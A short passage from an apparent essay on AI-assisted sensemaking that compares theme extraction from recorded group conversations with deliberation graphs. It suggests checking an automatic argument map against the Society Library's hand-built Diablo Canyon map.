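In *AI-assisted sensemaking*, Kabbara, Phan and colleagues (2025) work with material closer to the podcasts and videos that Joyce's group had in mind. They record small-group conversations and use language models to help people find and interpret themes across them. This is easier than building a deliberation graph. A theme such as "worries about rent" shows organisers what people talked about, but not which premises support which conclusions.

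Kabbara and colleagues tried a prototype in case studies with community partners. Pilots like these can show whether organisations find a tool useful, but testing an automatic map's accuracy would require comparing it with a map people made from the same sources. The Society Library already has such a map for Diablo Canyon. It could run its software on the same sources and count how many of the map's entries the software finds and how many it links correctly. Reviewers would have to judge any extra entries by hand, because the software might find arguments the analysts had missed.
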